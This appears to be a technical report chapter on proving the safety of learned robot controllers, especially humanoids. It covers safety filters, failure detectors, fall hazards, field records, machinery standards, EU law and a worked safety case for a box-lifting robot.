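Engineers can test a learned backup more rigorously. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, apply the sampling check described earlier for neural value functions to a backup controller derived from such a function. If any simulated run fails, they raise the threshold for a safe state to the highest value among the failures and try again with fresh states. Once a round produces no failures, they can be confident, with a risk of error $\beta$, that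 at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the remaining states is unsafe, provided each round uses

$$N\ge\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta}+1\right)$$

states. For $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $\beta=10^{-16}$, this is 75,683. A simulated car with three state variables needed four rounds. The limit applies to states drawn at random, so a policy that often steers the robot into the unsafe 0.1% would fail more often than the limit suggests.

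### Filters on humanoids

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, put a filter above the walking policy of a Unitree G1. It changes the commanded velocity instead of the joint commands, so its model needs only three numbers, two for the robot's position on the floor and one for its heading. A network trained on about six minutes of walking predicts how the robot's actual motion will differ from the command. The filter then enforces a barrier condition on average:

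$$\mathbb{E}[h(x_{k+1})]\ge\alpha\,h(x_k)$$

The function $h$ is positive when the robot is clear of obstacles. With $\alpha=0.9$, the condition allows $h$ to fall by at most a tenth of its current value per step, on average. A theorem uses this condition to bound the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps.

The simulated test used a moving point instead of a humanoid. In 100 runs of 2,000 steps at a commanded speed of 0.5 metres a second, violations stayed well below the chosen limit. The real G1 walked past fixed obstacles. With an ordinary filter, the robot either hit the obstacle or took almost twice as long. Outdoors, the robot avoided people even when its operator steered it straight at them. These hardware tests show that the filter can work, but Yang and colleagues do not report how many times they ran them, so its failure rate cannot be estimated from them.

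The probability limit also weakens over time. In the simulation settings it covers ten steps, or 0.1 seconds, and the limits for successive periods add up. An hour contains 36,000 such periods, so a limit of 0.1% for each would add up to 36, and a limit above 1 gives no information about a probability. To keep the hourly risk below 1%, the limit for each period would have to be about one in 3.6 million. The theorem also assumes a limit on how much the robot's motion varies, which the researchers estimated from their recordings.

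*CBF-RL* uses a filter only during training. A humanoid learned to climb stairs while the filter corrected its commands, then climbed without it. This training may well make the policy safer, but the robot now runs without the filter, which was the part engineers could check, so trials are the main evidence of safety.

Other groups have kept the filter on the robot. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) tests one on TOCABI, a humanoid with 33 joints whose control program runs 2,000 times a second. It mainly examines whether safety in a simple model of the robot's movement carries over to its full dynamics, including forces. The hardware tests include keeping both hands within set boundaries during tai chi movements and avoiding obstacles while a person operates the robot remotely. *Shield-Loco* (2026) applies a predictive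 filter to walking policies. The filter predicts the effect of a command before accepting it.

### Alarms for manipulation

A safety filter needs a formula for danger, and nobody has a good formula for failures such as a badly folded towel. For such tasks, researchers use failure detectors, which calculate a score while the robot works and raise an alarm when the score gets too high. The robot can then stop, go back a step or ask for help.

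In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained failure detectors only on successful runs, because robots can fail in too many ways to collect examples of each. In their best method, a network learns to turn familiar observations into ordinary random noise. If its output for a new observation is much larger than such noise, the detector treats the observation as unfamiliar and gives it a high score.

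They set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, the ranking method that Geng and colleagues used to compare networks:

1. Record the score throughout a number of successful runs that were not part of training.
2. Use some of these runs to calculate the average score at each moment.
3. For each of the remaining runs, find the largest amount by which its score rose above that average, allowing for moments when scores normally vary more.
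4. Sort these amounts and choose one with the same rank formula, using the permitted false-alarm rate as the risk. The threshold at each moment is the average score plus this allowance.

A new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so with a permitted rate of 5% it has at most a 5% chance of causing a false alarm.

This calculation sets no limit on missed failures, because it uses no failed runs. A detector that gave random scores would also keep false alarms to 5%, but it would catch only about 5% of failures.

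A 5% limit on false alarms requires at least 19 runs in step 3, but some of the hardware tests used only 12 to 18. With 12 runs, setting the threshold at the largest amount from those runs guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 7.7%.

Xu and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures that raise an alarm and the share of successes that do not. Guessing scores 50%. With the best method picked for each task, the average score was about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. If 5% of successful runs cause a false alarm, a balanced accuracy of 76% means that the detector catches 57% of failures. These averages somewhat overstate the performance a user could expect, since a user would have to choose one method before knowing which works best.

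Distribution shift can push false alarms above the limit. When the real robots started from unfamiliar conditions, such as a crumpled towel, thresholds set from ordinary runs sometimes triggered alarms in nearly every run, including successful ones. Resetting the thresholds using successful runs in those conditions helped, but a robot in a new workplace has no such runs yet.

*SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to detect failures on new tasks from the internal signals of a vision-language-action model. The network learns from both successful and failed runs of several tasks and adds less than a millisecond of computing per step. It gives each run a failure score, and the researchers measured how often a failed run scored higher than a successful one, where 50% is chance. In simulation, the better version averaged 78% on tasks it had not trained on. On a real arm, it reached 87% on familiar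 tasks but only 64% on new ones. With thresholds calibrated on familiar tasks, the false alarm rate on new tasks exceeded the chosen level in three of five benchmarks.

Later work includes *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) and *SAFECAST* (2026), which is about training and calibrating detectors for vision-language-action models.

An alarm must also come early enough. In a simulated task of placing a square nut on a rod, an older detector called STAC took 352 steps on average to raise an alarm, although the average run finished in 151. When Xu and colleagues let its threshold vary during the run, the average fell to 119. In one run, their own detector raised the alarm as the nut slipped from the gripper, soon enough to call for help but too late to prevent the drop.

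The detector in *SAFE* often flagged failures earlier than people did. In one simulated benchmark, it flagged 40% of failures after the first step. Almost nothing had happened by then, so it had probably recognized situations in which the policy tends to fail. The comparison with people also favours the detector, because when a robot froze or kept missing its grasp, they marked the failure only after a few seconds or several attempts.

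False alarms become a bigger problem as the robot improves. Suppose the box-lifting robot fails once in 1,000 lifts, and its detector catches 57% of failures with a 5% false-alarm rate. In 10,000 lifts, the detector would catch about six failures and raise about 500 false alarms, so workers would soon learn to ignore it. The real-robot test of *SAFE* had equal numbers of successful and failed runs, so it does not show how the detector would perform with a policy that rarely fails.

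### When cutting the power causes a fall

Every backup needs a safe state to bring the robot to. Many industrial arms have brakes that hold them still when the power goes off, but a standing humanoid falls when it loses power.

The G1 that Yang and colleagues used is 1.32 metres tall and weighs about 40 kilograms. If it toppled like a stiff, uniform pole of length $L$, its head would reach the floor at

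$$v=\sqrt{3gL}\approx 6.2 \text{ metres a second}$$

The fall would release about 260 joules, 13 times the robot's kinetic energy when it walks at 1 metre a second. From a starting lean of 3°, the fall would take about 1.2 seconds. A robot whose joints went limp would crumple instead, but it would release about the same energy.

The filter on the G1 does not prevent the robot from falling on someone. Its theorem treats a fall as a limited error in the robot's position, and the safety margin around the robot's centre is 0.38 metres. A person standing just outside that margin could still be under the robot when it falls.

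A better emergency stop would bring the robot to a standstill, have it put down its load and lower it into a crouch, and only then cut the power. Whether it can stop depends on its speed. In the simplest model of walking, a single mass on a light leg, a robot moving at speed $v$ with its centre of mass at height $z$ can stop with one step if it places its foot a distance

$$v\sqrt{z/g}$$

ahead of that centre. For the G1, with $z$ at about 0.66 metres, this is 26 centimetres at 1 metre a second and 78 at 3. If the robot can place its foot at most 40 centimetres ahead, it can stop in one step only from speeds below about 1.5 metres a second. A speed limit therefore helps to keep the robot in the recoverable set. The model leaves out slipping and the time it takes to swing the leg, so a proof would have to allow for both.

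When no step can prevent a fall, the robot can still control how it falls. If it first crouches until its centre of mass is 30 centimetres above the floor, the remaining fall releases about 120 joules instead of 260. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* trains a network to control the fall, aiming to protect the robot. The fall that damages the robot least may be towards a person, so protecting bystanders requires a reward that accounts for them. A learned falling policy also needs its own evidence, as the policy it replaces does.

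Limits on speed and force reduce the harm when a robot arm hits someone. If the moving part of the arm acts like a 5-kilogram mass and its padding compresses by one centimetre, the average force during the impact is about 16 newtons at 0.25 metres a second and 250 newtons at 1 metre a second. A program short enough to check easily can enforce such limits whatever the policy commands.

The same limits on speed and force can be dangerous in the legs. A humanoid that stumbles has to swing a leg quickly and push hard to catch itself, and a strict limit could turn the stumble into a fall. The arms can therefore have tighter limits than the legs, but slowing the arms does not protect people from the weight of a falling robot. Until engineers can show that a robot will reach a stable crouch from any state it may get into at work, people need to stay out of reach of a fall, allowing for its outstretched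 arms and anything it is carrying.

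## Field records, standards and safety cases

A robot at work encounters boxes, floors and people that its tests may not have included, so a record of its use can reveal failures that trials and simulations missed. To support a failure rate, the record must give both the number of failures and the amount of use for a stated software version. Published figures on humanoid robots usually give only one of the two.

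### What companies report

Figure AI, an American maker of humanoids, said in November 2025 that its robots had worked for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW factory in South Carolina and had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts. It gave a success rate above 99% and no human interventions per shift as targets, not measured results. At 72 parts an hour, a 99% success rate would mean a failed placement about every 80 minutes. Even if the robots had no dangerous failures in 1,250 hours, the failure-free bound would support a claim no stronger than one dangerous failure in about 420 hours.

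Agility Robotics said the same month that its humanoid Digit had moved more than 100,000 plastic crates at a warehouse in Georgia. That total doesn't measure how many crates, if any, Digit dropped. Both companies chose which figures to publish.

Boston Dynamics has more experience with robots that customers use, through its four-legged Spot. In 2024, the company described how it had added reinforcement learning to Spot's walking software. The learned network chooses settings for a hand-designed controller, which plans the steps, rather than commanding the joints directly. Engineers recreate the fleet's falls in simulation and test new software versions on the company's own robots before release.

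Using field records this way to find rare problems makes sense, but each release changes the software, so the falls the company counted before it may not reflect how often the robot falls now. A low fall rate for Spot would also be weak evidence that a humanoid whose network commands every joint would rarely fall.

Humanoid robots may soon have worked enough hours to support strong safety claims. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) quotes an official at China's industry ministry as saying that the country produced more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. If each worked for 100 hours, they would accumulate four million hours, more than the three million that would support a claim of at most one dangerous failure per million hours.

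However, those robots do not share one policy. Chinese companies released more than 330 models in 2025, according to Kommersant's *В Китае разработали систему стандартов для человекоподобных роботов*. Four million hours divided equally among 330 models would be about 12,000 hours each. If no failures occurred in that time, it would support a claim of at most one failure per 4,000 hours for each model. Someone would also have to record every failure in a common format.

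### Two half-marathons in Beijing

In April 2025, humanoid robots ran a public half-marathon in Beijing for the first time. *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that 21 robots started and six finished. According to *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (闫, 2026), operators had to guide them throughout. The winning robot took 2 hours and 40 minutes.

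A year later, the winning robot took 50 minutes and 26 seconds, averaging almost 7 metres a second. The Straits Times' *China's humanoid robot race showcases robotics strides* (2026) reports that there were 105 teams and that about 40% of the robots ran autonomously, while people steered the rest by remote control. Some robots tripped over kerbs, overheated until they smoked, or left the course, and human teams had to rescue them. Another fell over at the starting line, according to indy100's *China's humanoid robot smashes half marathon world record* (2026).

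Reporters disagreed even on which robot had the most visible fall. ECNS's *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half-marathon* (2026) says that the winner, Lightning, hit a barricade in the final sprint and finished after staff helped it. The Straits Times attributes the crash to a different robot of the same model, which was under remote control. That robot crossed the line in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, but the rules multiplied remote-controlled times by 1.2, which put it behind the winner. The second account explains the results better. A warehouse needs an incident log that identifies each robot and its software version, because reporters can confuse two robots even at a race with thousands of spectators.

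Calculating a failure rate from the mishaps would require a count of falls, rescues and finishers. Even if all 105 robots had run the full distance without falling, their 2,215 km would support only the claim that they fall at most once every 740 km on average. At that rate, a warehouse robot that walked 10 km a day for 250 days a year would fall more than three times a year. The race also allowed battery changes, started the robots at least 30 seconds apart and kept human runners on an adjacent course.

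Preparation for the race may have produced better evidence. In People's Daily Online's *China-developed humanoid robot breaks half-marathon record in Beijing* (2026), the robot maker Yobotics says its robot had run a half-marathon every day since March. That would be at most 49 runs, or about 1,030 km, before the race. A buyer would learn more from a list of every fall and repair during those runs than from the finishing time. Another team reports 27,300 hours of simulated running, but this appears to be training, in which robots are expected to fall, rather than a test of the finished policy.

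### Injuries and the lawsuit against Figure

Larry Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, found 41 robot-related deaths at work in the United States between 1992 and 2017. Most involved fixed industrial robots that struck someone while moving under their own power, and many happened during maintenance. Nobody recorded how many hours people spent near robots, so his count cannot be converted into a rate. The maintenance deaths still show that a hazard analysis has to cover technicians as well as the people who normally work beside the machine. Humanoids have no comparable public register of injuries, so the small number of known cases cannot show that they are safe.

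A lawsuit has raised doubts about Figure AI's internal records. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, alleging that the company dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives. He also alleges that Figure had no formal safety procedures or incident-reporting system when he joined, according to Gizmodo's *You must read this riveting whistleblower lawsuit about allegedly dangerous robots*.

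Thubron reports further allegations in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls* that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull and that one had cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction. Figure replied that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his claims were false.

These allegations and the denial don't establish how dangerous the robots are. But the claim about incident reporting matters for any field record, because an empty list of incidents is not evidence of safety if staff have no system for reporting them.

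### How machinery standards rate a control system

Machinery standards address rare failures mainly through requirements for safety functions. ISO 13849-1 sorts these functions into five performance levels by how often they may fail dangerously.

| Performance level | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|
| a | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
| c | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
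| d | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| e | 10 million to 100 million hours |

The designer finds the required level by asking how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. A serious injury, frequent exposure and some chance of escape lead to level d.

Manufacturers show this by taking known failure rates for parts such as relays and sensors and calculating the effect of duplicating them, rather than by testing each product for three million hours. If one channel of a stop circuit fails dangerously once in 50 years of continuous use, its rate is 2.3 failures per million hours, which is level c.

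A second channel can stop the robot when the first has failed. If a daily check finds and repairs any fault, two independent failures would overlap only about once in 8 billion hours. Both channels are much more likely to fail from a shared cause, such as heat or a damaged cable. If 2% of the failures affect both channels, the circuit fails about once in 22 million hours, well within the limit for level d.

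The calculation does not work for a learned policy. Two copies of one network will fail on the same input, and even separately trained networks may share weaknesses. The standard does not give ordinary software a failure rate based on worn parts either. It requires engineers to specify the program, review it and test it against the specification. They can do this for a short program that cuts the power when a measured speed exceeds a limit, but a network that controls walking has thousands of trained parameters and no comparable rule to check each one against.

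Hsu (2026), in *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap*, describes existing safety frameworks as designed for deterministic systems in controlled environments. But the standards still allow learned policies, because a certified safety function can limit the robot regardless of what the policy commands. The filters and backup controllers described earlier take the same approach.

Mantis Robotics (2026) says that its MR-1 arm can work without a fence because it detects nearby objects and adjusts its speed, and that an outside certifier rated all its safety functions at level d. These claims come from a press release, and the certificate is for a fixed arm with a 5-kilogram payload. It is evidence that modern sensing can meet the established standards, but it does not address the risk of a robot falling on someone, because this arm is bolted to the floor.

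Standards bodies from Ireland to India have adopted the current edition of ISO 10218-1, the main safety standard for industrial robots (ISO, 2025). It specifies safety functions more explicitly than the 2011 edition. Its usual remedy is to stop the arm, which does not make a humanoid safe if it needs power to stay upright.

### New standards for robots that balance or learn

The documents most relevant to learned humanoids are at different stages, and only one of them sets safety requirements for robots that balance.

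| Document | Issuing body | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 25785-1 | ISO technical committee 299 (robotics), working group 12 | Committee draft by June 2026 | Safety of balancing industrial robots |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Joint ISO and IEC committee on AI | In development when reported in early 2026 | AI in safety functions |
| ISO 18646-5 | ISO technical committee 299, working group 4 | Published July 2026 | Performance of legged robots |
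| Humanoid standards system | HEIS committee under China's industry ministry | Published 2026 | Framework for the whole industry |

**ISO 25785-1** is being drafted to cover robots that need active control to balance, which ISO's parallel draft for ordinary industrial mobile robots excludes. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade body, told a conference in Seoul in February 2026 that the project had begun in May 2025 and that publication was planned for about May 2028. ZDNet Korea reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part. According to DIN, a parallel European project, *prEN ISO 25785-1*, started in January 2026.

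The draft covers workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, such as a staff-only warehouse using the box-lifting robot. It does not cover homes, or robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. A separate second part will cover how an employer integrates the robot into a workplace, where many of the hazards arise. Until both parts are finished, a manufacturer has to justify its own way of handling falls.

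**ISO/IEC TS 22440** concerns AI that affects a safety function. Riccardo Mariani, a vice-president at the chip company Nvidia, told the same conference that the series covers risk analysis, failure modes, verification and monitoring. ZDNet Korea reports that the requirements are stricter for more complex models and also depend on how a system uses the model. Mariani recommends redundant and diverse components, and monitors that restrict the robot when it leaves its intended conditions. Nvidia sells a safety platform for robots, so it has a commercial interest in this approach.

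**ISO 18646-5**, a test standard for walking robots, was in the news in September 2026. Jin (2026), in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*, credits Chinese specialists with developing it and says that it assesses perception, understanding of tasks and independent decisions. The official scope is narrower. BSI's *Robotics. Performance criteria and related test methods for service robots* describes methods for evaluating locomotion and states that they are not intended for verifying or validating safety requirements. ISO (2026) assigns the document to its working group on service-robot performance.

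The corresponding standard for manipulation, ISO (2021), also leaves safety validation to other documents. Studies of walking policies badly need common tests, which would make it easier to compare two robots on the same stairs. But passing these tests would not justify a manufacturer's claim that people can safely stand beside the stairs.

**China's humanoid standards system** has six parts: common foundations, computing, components, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics. Ngày Nay reports that more than 120 research institutes, companies and users helped write it. The system is a framework for the industry, not a single test that a robot can pass or fail.

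In December 2026, the industry ministry proposed a separate, mandatory ethics standard that focuses on issues such as privacy and emotional dependence. One proposed rule would give each robot a unique, tamper-proof identifier. The identifier could help investigators link an accident to a machine, although they would still need to know which policy it was running.

In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and paid less attention to standards, which lagged behind the technology.

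### What EU law asks from January 2027

The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an outside assessment of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, even if the manufacturer follows all the relevant standards. The same applies to a learned safety system built into a complete machine.

The regulation also requires that the machine stay within its defined task and movement space, and that people can correct it at all times to keep it safe. Software that makes safety-related decisions must record data about them, and the manufacturer or operator must keep the data for a year.

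How the box-lifting robot's learned components are classified depends largely on which component prevents harm. If a conventional monitor limits the arm's speed, the learned lifting policy is not the safety component. A network that detects people and triggers the stop would be. A learned balance policy is harder to classify. If the manufacturer argues that people are safe because the robot stays upright, that policy is preventing injuries. Whether a network that stops learning before sale counts as "self-evolving" is also open to argument.

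Anyone who changes a robot, including by updating its software, can become legally responsible as a manufacturer if the original manufacturer did not plan for the change and it creates a new hazard or raises a risk. An operator who retrains the policy each week would have to check whether each version meets these conditions.

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems but not the Machinery Regulation, which sets its own start date.

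### Assuring a learned component with AMLAS

A safety case has to make the argument that the whole robot is safe in a particular warehouse, because a certificate for a stop circuit does not show this. The safety case divides that claim into smaller claims and links each to evidence.

For the learned parts, researchers at the University of York published a method in 2021 called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. It has six stages. Suppose that the box-lifting robot uses a neural network to detect people in camera images:

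1. **Scope.** Engineers state what the detector has to do for the robot to be safe, and under which operating conditions. The hazard analysis for the whole robot has to supply this requirement.
2. **Requirements.** They turn it into something measurable, such as missing no more than one approaching person in 10,000. They also list the changes the detector must tolerate, including poor light and people partly hidden by boxes.
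3. **Data.** They justify why the images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Ten thousand pictures of people standing upright would not cover a worker kneeling behind a pallet.
4. **Training.** They record how they chose and trained the network, and test it during development.
5. **Verification.** They test the finished network on data that its developers did not use. By the failure-free bound, a limit of one miss in 10,000 requires about 30,000 independent approaches without a miss.
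6. **Deployment.** They test the detector inside the robot, and decide what the robot does when a camera fails or an image looks unfamiliar.

Each stage produces evidence and a written argument for using it. If verification reveals a problem, the engineers go back to an earlier stage.

The detector learns from labelled images, the kind of training AMLAS was designed for. A walking policy trained by reinforcement learning creates its own data as it moves, and its reward may omit a hazard. *AMLAS-RL* (2025) adapts the method to reinforcement learning, with a wheeled vehicle as its example. This example does not test the hardest part of a safety argument for a humanoid, which, unlike the vehicle, may fall when it stops.

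### A safety case for the box-lifting robot

Suppose the manufacturer wants to claim that the robot is acceptably safe among trained adults while it lifts closed boxes of 5 to 15 kilograms on a dry, level floor. A first version of the safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard list is complete enough | Hazard analysis, incident records, deliberate search for failures | An unknown hazard may be missing |
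| Conditions stay within the stated limits | Box scale, floor inspections, training records | The floor may get wet between inspections |
| The hands stay below 0.25 m/s within one metre of a person | Certified speed monitor, detector assured with AMLAS, proof for a model of the hand | The detector may miss someone, and the proof omits the elbow |
| Dropped boxes do not hit anyone | 194 successes in 200 trial lifts | The trials allow up to 3.8 failed lifts an hour |
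| The robot does not fall on anyone | Walking trials, simulation, adversarial tests | The fall rate is uncertain, and no certified stop keeps the robot upright |

The last two claims fail. If the six unsuccessful lifts included drops, the trials show that drops are common enough to plan for. The claim about falls is even weaker, and the speed limit on the hands doesn't support it.

Suppose, for illustration, that the robot falls once in 200 hours and someone is within its reach for one minute in every hour. It would then fall with someone within reach about once in 12,000 hours. A fleet of 100 robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, would have about 17 such falls a year.

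Keeping people away from the robot is much easier than making it fall a thousand times less often and demonstrating that rate again after each update. The manufacturer could put a fence around the robot, with a gate that stays locked until the robot has crouched and its power is off. If the robot falls while crouching, the gate is still locked and nobody is beside it, so the learned crouching policy does not need a safety certificate.

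Suppose the lock just meets level d, with one dangerous failure per million hours, and a daily check finds any fault. The chance that the lock is broken at a random moment is then about 1.2 in 100,000. If people walked in as often as before whenever it was broken, the robot would fall with someone in reach about once in a billion hours. This calculation assumes that the fence is high and wide enough, and that the lock's failures are independent of the robot's falls.

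Replacing the gate with a light beam would take much more space. Machinery designers commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres a second. If the robot takes three seconds to put down its box and crouch, a person could cover 4.8 metres. The beam would have to be at least that far outside the area the robot could fall into, and people's safety would again depend on the learned policy.

With the fence in place, maintenance is the weakest point of the safety argument. Suppose a technician spends one hour a month inside the fence with each robot while it is standing and switched on. At one fall in 200 hours, the fleet of 100 would have six falls a year near technicians. Lock failures would lead to about one such fall in 5,000 years. The manufacturer should therefore work next on a support frame and a rule for working on the robot with the power off, because further trials of the lifting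 policy would barely change the risk.

The revised safety case covers a different use from the one the manufacturer wanted, since people no longer work beside the robot. The 200 trial lifts still help a buyer judge how useful the robot is, but the safety case no longer relies on them. If the manufacturer later wants to remove the fence, it will need evidence for the claims that failed in the first version.

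### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, an expert on system safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports the claim and explain away evidence against it. She thinks they should start by trying to show that the system is unsafe.

The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 supports this criticism. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the Nimrod's safety case was full of errors and had missed serious fire hazards. The people preparing it had widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades.

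Haddon-Cave nevertheless recommended keeping safety cases, but making them shorter, clearer and more focused on the risks. Supporters of safety cases say that a written argument gives critics specific claims to attack. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) makes such criticism part of the process. Reviewers record each doubt as a possible "defeater", and the engineers must resolve it or openly accept that it remains.

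This reply is persuasive only if the reviewers have the time, independence and authority to stop a release. Recording doubts does little good if the same team can dismiss them before a launch. There is little controlled evidence that such reviews catch more hazards than other methods.

The employer could pay an outside team to look for ways the box-lifting robot might injure someone, and agree beforehand which findings would stop its use. A team trying to refute the first version of the safety case would soon have asked what happens when the robot falls and who goes inside the fence to repair it, while engineers defending that version might have just kept adding trial lifts.
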